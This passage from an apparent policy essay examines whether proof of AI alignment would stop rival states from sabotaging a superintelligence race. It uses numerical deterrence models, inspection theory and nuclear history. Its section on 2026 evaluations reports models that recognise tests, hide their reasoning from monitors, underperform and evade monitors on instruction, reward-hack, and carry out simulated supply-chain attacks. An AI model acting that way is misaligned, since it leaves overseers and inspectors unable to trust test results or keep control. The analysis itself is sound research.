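Proof changes the decision only if the rival would sabotage the project without it but not with it. For the first rival, this is true when the cost of sabotage is between 12.7 and 32.4. For the second, the range is much narrower, from 57.8 to 64.3. Below that range, the second rival attacks despite the proof, and above it, fear of the consequences would have stopped it anyway. So proof might change even a very frightened government's decision, but only if the risk of war had already almost deterred it.

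With the same values for s and c, a perfect proof is enough to change the rival's decision when D is less than 25 divided by d. The LessWrong post puts d, the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage, at more than 50%. At exactly 50%, a perfect proof would be enough only if the rival regarded domination as less than half as bad as losing control.

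If the two disasters are equally bad, as Katzke and Futerman assume, the rival would need to put the chance of dominance below 25% for the proof to change its decision. If control were certain to bring dominance, the proof would make no difference, because the rival would expect a loss of 100 either way.

James Fearon himself would probably put d quite low. In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI will not make possible a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Such an attack would be extremely complicated and impossible to test under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. Proof of alignment could considerably reassure a government that shared his view and had little fear of anything less than a strategic monopoly.

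However, the model depends on what the rival believes, and the rival may not believe Fearon. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, even if they are mistaken. Delaney expects China's beliefs to be fairly accurate, because China has strong reasons to watch American projects and American security probably can't keep it out. But even good spies might not learn whether an American system could track Chinese submarines.

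Friendly governments are the easiest to reassure because they mostly fear that the developer will lose control of its superintelligence, and have little fear that it will use a controlled one against them. Proof of alignment would therefore probably do the most to reassure the countries that were already least likely to attack.

### Where the model is weak

All the numbers are invented, and nobody can measure most of the quantities they stand for. The three cases therefore show what could happen but give no evidence about which case describes China. The two general results are more reliable because they depend only on the relative sizes of the quantities, so doubling U, D and c together would change none of the decisions.

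The two harms are hard to compare, though, and people have disagreed sharply about how to put the end of humanity and the loss of national independence on one scale, as the model does. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. For Compton, U was vastly greater than D. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which puts D above U. If a rival held that view, with U at 100, D at 150 and d at 0.8, proof of alignment would raise sH from 91.2 to 95.8, even though its estimate of d stayed the same. The proof would make the end of humanity less likely, but it would also make the loss of independence, which this rival fears more, more likely.

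Some governments may refuse to trade the two dangers off, and instead require each to fall below some tolerable level before they leave a project alone. Even perfect proof of alignment would then satisfy one requirement without helping to meet the other. This strengthens the model's pessimistic conclusion.

The model also treats dominance as all or nothing, whereas the declining country in Fearon's 1995 argument loses out in any peace it makes with a stronger neighbour. Suppose the first rival expected to lose 20 even if the leader gained a large advantage without becoming dominant. Its figure after the proof would be 20.6 instead of 12.7, just high enough to sustain the threat. The extra loss could include the cost of deterrence. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. That yearly cost might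 be very high against a country whose superintelligence kept inventing weapons.

On the other side, the argument omits the benefits a rival might expect from another country's superintelligence, such as new medicines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM may assume a kind of defensive realism, the theory that states care first about survival and security. A government with other priorities might take those benefits into account, and proof that the system was under control would make them more likely.

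Like Fearon's article, the model treats each state as a single rational person, but leaders and citizens may have very different values of D. If d is 0.8, citizens who put D at 30 would have a figure of 19.8 after the proof and could just barely accept leaving the project alone. Their leaders, who might lose power and perhaps their lives, could put D at 90 and still want to attack. The model also can't capture the wars Powell describes that come from power struggles between domestic factions, which would not happen if each state were a single actor.

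Finally, there may be more than one rival, though *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) makes the natural simplification of modeling the race as a contest between the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage if any one rival finds a project unacceptable. If there are four rivals and the proof has an independent 70% chance of satisfying each, it has only a 24% chance of satisfying all four.

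### How proof could embolden the leader

The model assumes that the leader will build superintelligence whatever happens. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect a leader's decision to start a recursion to depend on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. If they are right, the leader's fear of losing control also protects its rivals, and proof of alignment would remove that protection.

The second rival might instead have to decide earlier, when the project it could sabotage may never become a recursion. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader will go ahead while control is uncertain and a 90% chance once control is proved. Multiplying its earlier figures by these chances gives 19.3 before the proof, just below the cost of sabotage, so the rival holds off. After the proof the result is 52.0, so it attacks. In this case the proof creates a new threat, although it makes the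 AI itself safer.

Proof also makes the leader harder to deter. Suppose the leader would gain 50 from a superintelligence it controlled and lose 100 from one it didn't. It sees an 80% chance that rivals will wreck the project, in which case it would lose 5 in chips and time. With a 30% chance of losing control, the gamble is worth −3 on average, so the leader stays out. With a 1% chance, the gamble is worth 5.7 and the leader goes ahead, even though it still expects its project to be wrecked. To deter it, rivals would have to raise its loss from a wrecked project above about 12.

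Proof of alignment would strengthen an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats of sabotage would still help, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. This answer depends partly on the recursion looking dangerous to the state that runs it. Proof of alignment would remove much of that danger, leaving mainly the danger from rivals.

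Proof of alignment would mainly embolden cautious governments. A leader reckless enough to accept a high chance of losing control would start a recursion with or without it, so the proof would change that leader's behaviour very little and would make everyone safer from an accident.

The leader might also publish its alignment method. Other countries could then control their own systems, and a rival close behind might choose to race rather than sabotage the leader. That could keep the capability gap small, or it could leave several governments unafraid of their own AIs and with strong reasons to hurry. In either case, the proof would have changed who was willing to race, which the basic model leaves out. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also raise the possibility that states might go to war to secure the advantages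 of advanced AI as well as to deny them to others.

### Proof that comes too late

Engineers can't prove anything about a finished system until it is finished, and by then it may be too late for a rival to act. The owner may have copied the system to many places or used it to find intruders. Better AI surveillance might also, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, have made covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only costlier attacks. In the model, s falls and c rises as the project advances.

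Katzke and Futerman think any attack would have to come before the superintelligence exists. They argue that if rivals could still deter its owner afterwards, the system would not have given its owner a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that strong evidence of alignment may not be available before then, because nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of a recursion without risking the disaster the tests are meant to rule out.

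This is a problem even for the first rival, which proof would reassure. Suppose it is watching an unfinished project and thinks there is a 70% chance that the final tests will prove the system aligned, leaving p at 0.01, and a 30% chance that they will show that the owner is almost sure to lose control, with p at about 0.98. The weighted average is the original 0.30.

If sabotage will be as easy after the tests as it is now, the rival should wait. It will then attack only if the results are bad, and its expected loss is about 23, compared with about 28 if it attacks at once. But if the chance of success will fall from 0.8 to 0.2 by then, a late attack would increase the rival's expected loss even after bad results. A rival that waits would therefore never attack, and its expected loss would be 40.5, so it does better to attack now. It sabotages a project that it thinks is probably safe and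 would have left alone if it had seen the proof.

With these numbers, waiting is better only if the rival believes late sabotage would still have at least a 63% chance of working. This is a good argument for Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal that states keep their AI projects open to sabotage, because a government that can still act later has less reason to act now. The leader may see it differently, since it would be most exposed while waiting for proof of alignment.

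Evidence would help more if it came before the recursion began and covered the methods the leader meant to use. A rival could then judge the danger of losing control while it still had a choice. But the leader would also have this evidence while it was still deciding whether to start.

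## What evidence of alignment could tell a rival

In practice, no government could offer a rival anything like the proof imagined above. Today it could offer test results, reports from outside auditors and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Foreign experts would want to know whether the system obeys, whom it obeys, and what those people will tell it to do.

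### Whom it obeys and what they will order

Most technical evidence of alignment concerns whether the system obeys. Engineers can give a model thousands of instructions, including some it cannot carry out honestly, and count how often it does something other than what they asked.

A rival could also learn something about whom an AI obeys. Developers train models to rank instructions so that the developer's rules override a user's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, withstood 99.99% of test attacks in which users tried to override higher-ranking instructions. A rival could infer that outsiders would struggle to take over such a system. But the test doesn't show who writes the highest-ranking instructions. That could be a company's engineers, a president or a general, and it could change after an election or a theft of the model's weights.

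Nuclear weapons have a comparable safeguard in permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised launches. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that these locks restrain individuals but leave the military as a whole free to fire.

A rival can learn almost nothing from technical evidence of alignment about what the owner will order. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift problem", in which a government's aims change because new people take office or the same people change their minds. They add that adversaries may expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. A viral post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, supposedly by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek, illustrates this fear. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*,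 the writer compared Anthropic building superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. One unverified post is poor evidence of what Beijing thinks, but better proof that Anthropic controls its models would do little to reassure its author.

### What a clean test record is worth

Tests give limited evidence even of whether a system will obey. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews mathematical results on the subject, including one by Agarwal showing that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify how a system will behave across an unlimited range of situations. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. A superintelligence running military research would not be working under such conditions.

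A long record without failures is still some evidence of alignment. If a model passes all 1,000 independent tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But that would allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million important actions, and the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

A model's test results won't match its behaviour in use if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. Those models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

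A rival should therefore ask how likely an uncontrollable system would be to pass the tests. In the earlier model, the government that mostly feared a loss of control put the chance of one at 30% and would drop its threat if that chance fell below about 12%. Suppose a controllable system always passes. If an uncontrollable one would pass only 5% of the time, a pass cuts the government's estimate to about 2%. If an uncontrollable one could recognize the tests and pass 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 28%. To end the threat, the tests would have to catch at least 69% of uncontrollable systems, and nobody knows how to measure that share for systems smarter than the people testing them.

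### What developers could show in 2026

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, after a swarm of the company's AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation that summer. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reports that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

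A rival could reasonably see this as progress, but OpenAI designed and marked the tests, and some flags remained even after the number halved. A foreign government would want to choose its own tests, as Britain has done. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra carry out supply-chain attacks, which slip malware into software that others rely on, in simulated environments. Astra wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories. A rival could learn from this how much harm Astra might do on its owner's orders, but not how reliably it follows those orders.

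Astra also often recognised that it was being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at high effort. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the limitations section of its system card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable across settings. A rival would probably believe that warning.

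Developers also look for signs of cheating in the chain of thought that models like Astra write before answering, but this evidence is getting worse. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said Astra hides its thinking most when it knows that someone is monitoring it, according to Hindustan Times. But OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and monitors that see only Astra's actions do better than they did with Sol, according to Forkast.

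For a rival, the most worrying result came from experiments in which OpenAI told Astra to deceive. Astra underperformed on tests undetected when researchers instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage they had requested. OpenAI stresses that these findings depend mostly on explicit instructions to evade monitoring. That should reassure OpenAI, which won't normally give such instructions, but a foreign inspector has to assume that the owner might. An obedient model could hide its abilities from inspectors on its owner's orders, so the more obedient it is, the less a rival can rely on its answers.

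Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thought developers could not yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. He was speaking for himself, and he said any figure for the risk of an AI takeover was subjective. Still, a foreign intelligence service would probably trust a well-placed insider's doubts more than a company's launch announcement, and it would conclude that American developers might well lose control of a superintelligence.

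### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even if the tests were excellent, a rival would still have to know that the model it tested was the one the owner was using. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that outside evaluations now rely almost entirely on trusting the developer. Developers also often change a model after outsiders test it and before releasing it.

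Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. A protected area of a chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights or code. Inspectors record the hash during the test and compare it with the hash of the model in use. Inspectors can also re-run part of the original training to confirm that it produces the same weights. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this might take one to four years to develop, but they were unsure whether existing chips could withstand a government determined to tamper with them.

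A matching fingerprint shows that two model files are identical, but the owner might have another model. Inspectors could look for signs that a much more capable model was being used in the economy or the armed forces. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that its use in AI research or hacking would be hard to spot. A rival worried about an intelligence recursion or an early cyberweapon would most want to find those uses.

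The owner could also retrain the model after the inspectors left. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A secure record of every change would help inspectors check whether the current model was a slightly altered copy of the one they had approved. But even a slight alteration can remove a refusal, and the record would have to cover every copy of the model.

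### Successors

In a recursion, the owner would soon replace the tested model with a successor that the tested model had helped design. A rival would then need evidence about the process that produces each generation as well as about one finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the related point that a verifier may want to know a model's training history and innate properties as well as its behavior.

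Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help build a successor only if the successor kept the same guarantees, including this rule. They think this would be extremely difficult, and even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing the guarantees on intact, they would have about an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations and a 61% chance of surviving 50. The real odds are unknown. They might improve if better AIs were also better at alignment, but they could also get worse, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect each stage of a recursion to bring new control problems.

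According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI that its designers have aligned may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. A rival might therefore accept laboratory evidence that an American superintelligence is aligned and still doubt that it would stay aligned in a contest with a Chinese one.

### Why openness is costly

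A government could settle some of these doubts by letting foreign inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom allow enough inspection. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth trying, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two states cannot make a deal.

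A simplified version of their argument shows how the gain from cheating affects the amount of openness needed. Let G be what a state gains by cheating successfully and L what it loses if inspectors catch it. A state should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is greater than G/(G + L). Inspectors therefore need to catch more than half of all attempts when G equals L, and more than 90% when G is nine times L. A state that thought superintelligence would bring a strategic monopoly would expect G to be enormous, so its rivals would have to watch it very closely.

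Coe and Vaynman also show that a big prize need not prevent a deal. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, some level of inspection would always work, however strong the temptation to cheat. States fail to reach deals because inspectors would also pick up other information.

Coe and Vaynman give Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes were over, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the American invasion in 2003. A state with a well-behaved AI could likewise look guilty if it restricted inspections to protect other secrets.

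Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to need more intrusive inspections if it is small, quick to produce or deploy, and similar to civilian technology. An AI model has all three features once it exists, since its owner can copy it quickly and use the same model for medicine and for war. Nobody can count the copies from outside, whereas the great powers managed to limit their largest warships between the world wars because spies could count them without inspections.

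AI inspectors might also pick up unusually valuable information. Scher and Thiergart say a thorough evaluation may require training the model further or examining its internals. That access could help a rival copy the model or learn how its owner built it. Visitors to a data centre might learn where a saboteur should strike. Mutual assured AI malfunction treats that exposure as partly a benefit, but the owner would be giving up some of its own security to persuade its rival not to attack.

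Technology could make the trade-off less severe. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure chips that run only software both sides have approved, or an AI evaluator, trusted by both, that examines a model and reports only the result. They also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less. Most of these methods need years of research. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology and could help reveal a hidden copy. Inspections that check only for forbidden projects, not alignment, would need less access.

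### An AI that refuses to dominate

The best hope against a government's unknown future orders is to build an AI that would refuse the dangerous ones. Patell and Guest discuss systems that would not help their own operators threaten another country's survival, even when directly instructed to. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could agree on rules for how their AIs behave, including a ban on carrying out military first strikes.

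In the earlier model, even perfect proof of obedience could not reassure the rival that saw an 80% chance of dominance. If a credible refusal cut that chance to 20%, the threat would end as long as the chance of losing control was below about 8.5%.

But the rival would have to verify much more than obedience. It would need to know that the AI would still refuse when skilled people with full access to it tried to make it comply. Users have often found ways to make models do things their developers had forbidden, and Astra's good results came from tests against attackers who could not retrain it. The rival would also need to know that nobody could remove the refusal later, and that the owner had no unrestricted copy. Developers usually add refusals late in training, so an earlier version without them probably exists unless someone has deleted it. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret systems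 might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

The main difference between proving that an AI will refuse certain orders and proving that it obeys is the owner's interest in the result. An owner wants its AI to obey, so it will look hard for failures and try to fix them, and its rivals benefit from this work. A refusal restricts the owner. If the owner ever wanted dominance, it would have the strongest reason to fake or remove the refusal, and the engineers and computing power to do so. Ordinary use wouldn't expose a fake, because the owner would not give the forbidden orders until it was ready for the AI to carry them out.

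The refusal would also have to cover inventions that are useful for other purposes. An AI could decline to plan an attack on submarines and still help oceanographers design sensors that could detect them. Blocking all such research would mean giving up many useful inventions, which would tempt the owner to relax the rule. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AIs should behave, but countries could still disagree about what that rule requires. If an AI helped defend Taiwan, Washington might see it as protecting the island, while Beijing would see it as interfering in China.

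A permanent refusal could also make the AI less safe. Engineers reduce the risk of accidents partly by keeping the ability to change an AI's goals, and Patell and Guest warn that locking in the refusal would probably require suppressing that ability. If locking it in raised the chance of losing control from 1% to 10%, the frightened rival in the example would go back to threatening sabotage. The same technology could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

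Patell and Guest think the idea could still be useful despite these problems. Rivals may be unsure that dominance is possible or that the United States wants it, so a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. Scher and Thiergart think agreed rules might be easy enough to be worth trying even if they were not robust. A refusal might not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. Even a refusal that the owner could remove in six months could be valuable if the rival could see the removal begin.

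## Whether states would attack a system its owner controls

No state has yet faced a rival with a superintelligence, so the closest evidence of how governments might behave comes from nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb, like a controlled superintelligence, is dangerous because of what its owner might do with it. Nuclear history therefore offers a rough test of MAIM's prediction that fear of such a weapon is enough to provoke sabotage.

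### Why Washington did not attack China

In the early 1960s the United States was far stronger than China, which had only a few nuclear sites. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct how two American presidents dealt with the prospect of a Chinese bomb. According to one adviser, John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s." William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, remembered him musing that an anonymous aircraft could destroy the Chinese facilities.

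Kennedy's officials worried that a Chinese nuclear test would impress other Asian countries, make communism look like the future and push America's friends in the region to seek terms with Beijing. Some also feared that India and then Japan would build bombs. Proof that China could keep its bombs safe from accidents would not have eased any of these worries.

The CIA searched for China's nuclear sites with spy planes and satellites, and American officials discussed commando raids with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, sent the defense secretary a study of how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes options that ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. Kennedy's administration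 also asked the Soviet Union to join in action against the program, but Moscow refused.

The main argument against attacking China's nuclear program came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia. He reasoned that China's leaders would have to be careful because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America. He also thought they mainly wanted to deter attacks on their own territory.

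In April 1964 he examined the possible attacks. American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the sites completely. The Nationalists couldn't mount their own air raid, and the United States had no agents in China who could do the job. A team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs, dropped by parachute, could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would set China back only four or five years, and the Chinese would probably rebuild underground. American intelligence might have missed some of the sites, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

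On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." Johnson and his advisers kept open the possibility of attacking China's nuclear sites if war broke out, and of acting jointly with the Soviets. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October. Burr and Richelson think the president also wanted to avoid a wider war in Asia, and he faced an election within weeks. They conclude that the forecast of a cautious nuclear China proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears.

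This history supports MAIM's claim that a controlled weapon can lead a government to plan sabotage, though it also shows a government deciding that it could tolerate the weapon. But Robert Johnson's reassurance depended on American superiority, which a few Chinese bombs would leave in place. China could not reassure itself in the same way about an American superintelligence that might destroy its ability to retaliate. Even Johnson's reassurance was disputed in 1964, when George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, objected that losing two or three of its top cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

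The Americans also misjudged the timing. They assumed China would make its first bomb from plutonium, but it was enriching uranium. Robert Johnson had been led to believe that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou might never be finished, although it was already producing uranium for weapons. On 15 October a CIA official reported that a test could come at any time and would come within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. A government relying on spies to catch an intelligence recursion could make equally large mistakes.

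### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

Israel acted on a similar fear in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Saddam Hussein's Osirak reactor. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but ten years later the country was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the nuclear site. Scott Silverstone, a professor at the US Military Academy, uses the term "preventive war paradox" for attacks like this, which succeed as operations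 but leave the attacker less safe in the long run.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which wanted to delay an Iranian bomb. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without an airstrike, and no one admitted responsibility. David Abecassis of MIRI estimates that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

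He thinks a similar attack on AI would be harder, because different organisations run different kinds of hardware and could turn off the power before a worm spread far. A developer could also go back to the last good copy if its training run were corrupted. Stuxnet therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that states will use covert sabotage, but gives less support to their hope that sabotage will be enough.

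In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States joined in later that month. Both said they were preventing an Iranian bomb. Days after the first strikes, before anyone could know the result, Chellaney (2025) argued in an opinion piece, *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, that Israel was using force to keep its regional nuclear monopoly and might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. The strikes did not end the conflict. By April 2026, Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) discussed the dangers of another war.

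Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The motives are similar, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and Russia would be sabotaging a country that could destroy them.

### When governments choose force

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack if they thought the owner of the facilities might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The owner seemed more threatening if it was highly autocratic, had fought the other state before, or had a conflicting foreign policy.

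If governments judged AI projects in the same way, proof of alignment would not remove their main reasons for attacking. A rival would still remember its last war with the owner and still disagree with the owner about Taiwan or Ukraine.

The same research also suggests that attacks would be rare. Good Authority, a politics site, argued before the 2025 strikes that states typically attack suspected nuclear facilities only if they have a history of violent conflict with the rival, and that most attacks came during wars already under way. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, which may help explain why the United States took the idea of attacking China so seriously. In August 1969, as Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites, but it is unclear whether it meant to do so.

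Governments also have reason to hesitate because attacks can backfire. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that air strikes can push a weapons programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Limited attacks may halt a programme temporarily, but a country with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the risk of military retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This seems to answer the objection that MAIM's threats are too dangerous to carry out, but the study concerns programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. American retaliation could destroy China, a far greater danger than the painful retaliation Israel risked from Iraq in 1981.

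### Whether the saboteur would dare

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American project, because in 2018 the United States threatened to answer a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state might risk war to remove a mortal threat, but it has less reason to do so for an attack that may only delay the project by a few months.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy in support of their own position. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying exactly which attacks would prompt one, and that no rival has brought down the US power grid. They conclude that vague threats can deter.

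If they are right, the threat also deters sabotage. Cutting the power to a data centre is a step on MAIM's escalation ladder, and an attack on a large power plant is close to what the generals warned against. China therefore has a reason to keep its attacks small and secret.

The objection applies much more strongly to missile strikes than to covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that spy agencies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centres, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. Stuxnet suggests that governments will also carry out sabotage.

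A threatened state might also exploit the danger of escalation without wanting a war. Kluth recalls how Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, because both would die, but each can do things that make a fire more likely. Similarly, China could begin with limited sabotage, and the United States might back down for fear of what could follow. This makes MAIM's threats more believable, but it does so by raising the risk of escalation.

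### Whether an attack could look legitimate

Wildeford and Delaney observe that people now accept training AI but not bombing data centres. The American debate over attacking China shows why this matters. Robert Johnson expected critics to accuse Washington of refusing to accept China as a major power, and even of racism. He thought other countries might accept an attack if China had openly violated a worldwide arms control agreement or had attacked someone, but it had done neither.

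Nuclear law has since changed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and Wildeford and Delaney note that for other countries, building a bomb is itself a fairly clear red line. No treaty sets a similar limit on training an AI system. A state that attacked a data centre today would therefore be in much the same position as Washington in 1964, facing a frightening rival but unable to cite a rule that the rival had broken.

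The change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would probably have to come before a crisis for the threat to be believable. A government that was sure it would otherwise be destroyed might attack regardless of what others thought, but one that only suspected a serious danger, as Washington did in 1964, might be deterred by the political consequences.

Warning a rival can also make an attack less likely to succeed. In September 1964 William Bundy, a senior State Department official, suggested that the secretary of state could hint in a speech at preventive action against China. Robert Johnson replied that a warning could help China foil the attack, spread fears of war and give Beijing a justification for building the bomb. MAIM depends on such warnings because a secret threat cannot deter anyone. But the more a state reveals about how it would carry out the threat, the easier it is for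 the target to defend itself.

### Whether a determined racer would stop

Even if the threat is believable, a state might still race if halting its programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

Let W be what the state would gain if its project survived, s the chance that sabotage destroys the project, and k any harm that sabotage does beyond the loss of the project. The state does better by racing if (1 − s)W is greater than sk. If k is zero, as Rehman and his colleagues in effect assume, the state should race whenever there is any chance of success. If W is 100 and s is 0.8, rivals can deter it only if k is more than 25.

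Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay a project. In effect, he thinks s is low, so rivals would have to raise k by attacking things unrelated to AI. In two tabletop exercises he has seen, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both projects, but he has not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped one. He admits that this is a limited sample. The players also did not risk losing real cities.

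Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. The algebra can include this as a cost h that the state pays whether or not anyone attacks. With W at 100, s at 0.8, k at 15 and h at 10, racing is worth −2 on average, so the state stays out. But the protection may work, and if it cut s to 0.6, racing would be worth 21 and the state would go ahead. The reply therefore succeeds only if data centres stay vulnerable even after their owners have spent a lot defending them.

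They also argue that a state that hardened its project, refused inspections and ignored a series of small attacks would confirm its belligerent intentions, so its rivals could justifiably consider stronger measures. This inference is shaky, because a state under attack has good reason to protect itself whatever it intends. Saddam Hussein's government tried harder to build a bomb after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, and anyone who looked only at that later effort would have concluded that Israel had been right.

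Delay may be more valuable than Abecassis allows. Robert Johnson saw little point in setting China back four or five years, because China would get its bomb anyway and the bomb would be just as dangerous. A race to superintelligence is different if the danger comes from the capability gap between rivals. If sabotage delays a leader that is four months ahead by six months, it falls two months behind. A rival that only wanted to prevent a large lead might be satisfied with that, although the former leader would then have the same reason to sabotage the rival. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence, so delay alone achieves much less for its purposes.

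Abecassis accepts that leaders are often averse to risk, and that near certainty of losing a huge investment could deter them. He also expects governments to be reluctant to restrain their own companies for fear of losing whatever chance they have of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected the kind of response they describe.

Rehman and his colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this risk comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair answer if states would threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended. If they might not, encouraging governments to treat a rival's research as a reason to attack could add to the danger.

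### What governments have said and done about AI

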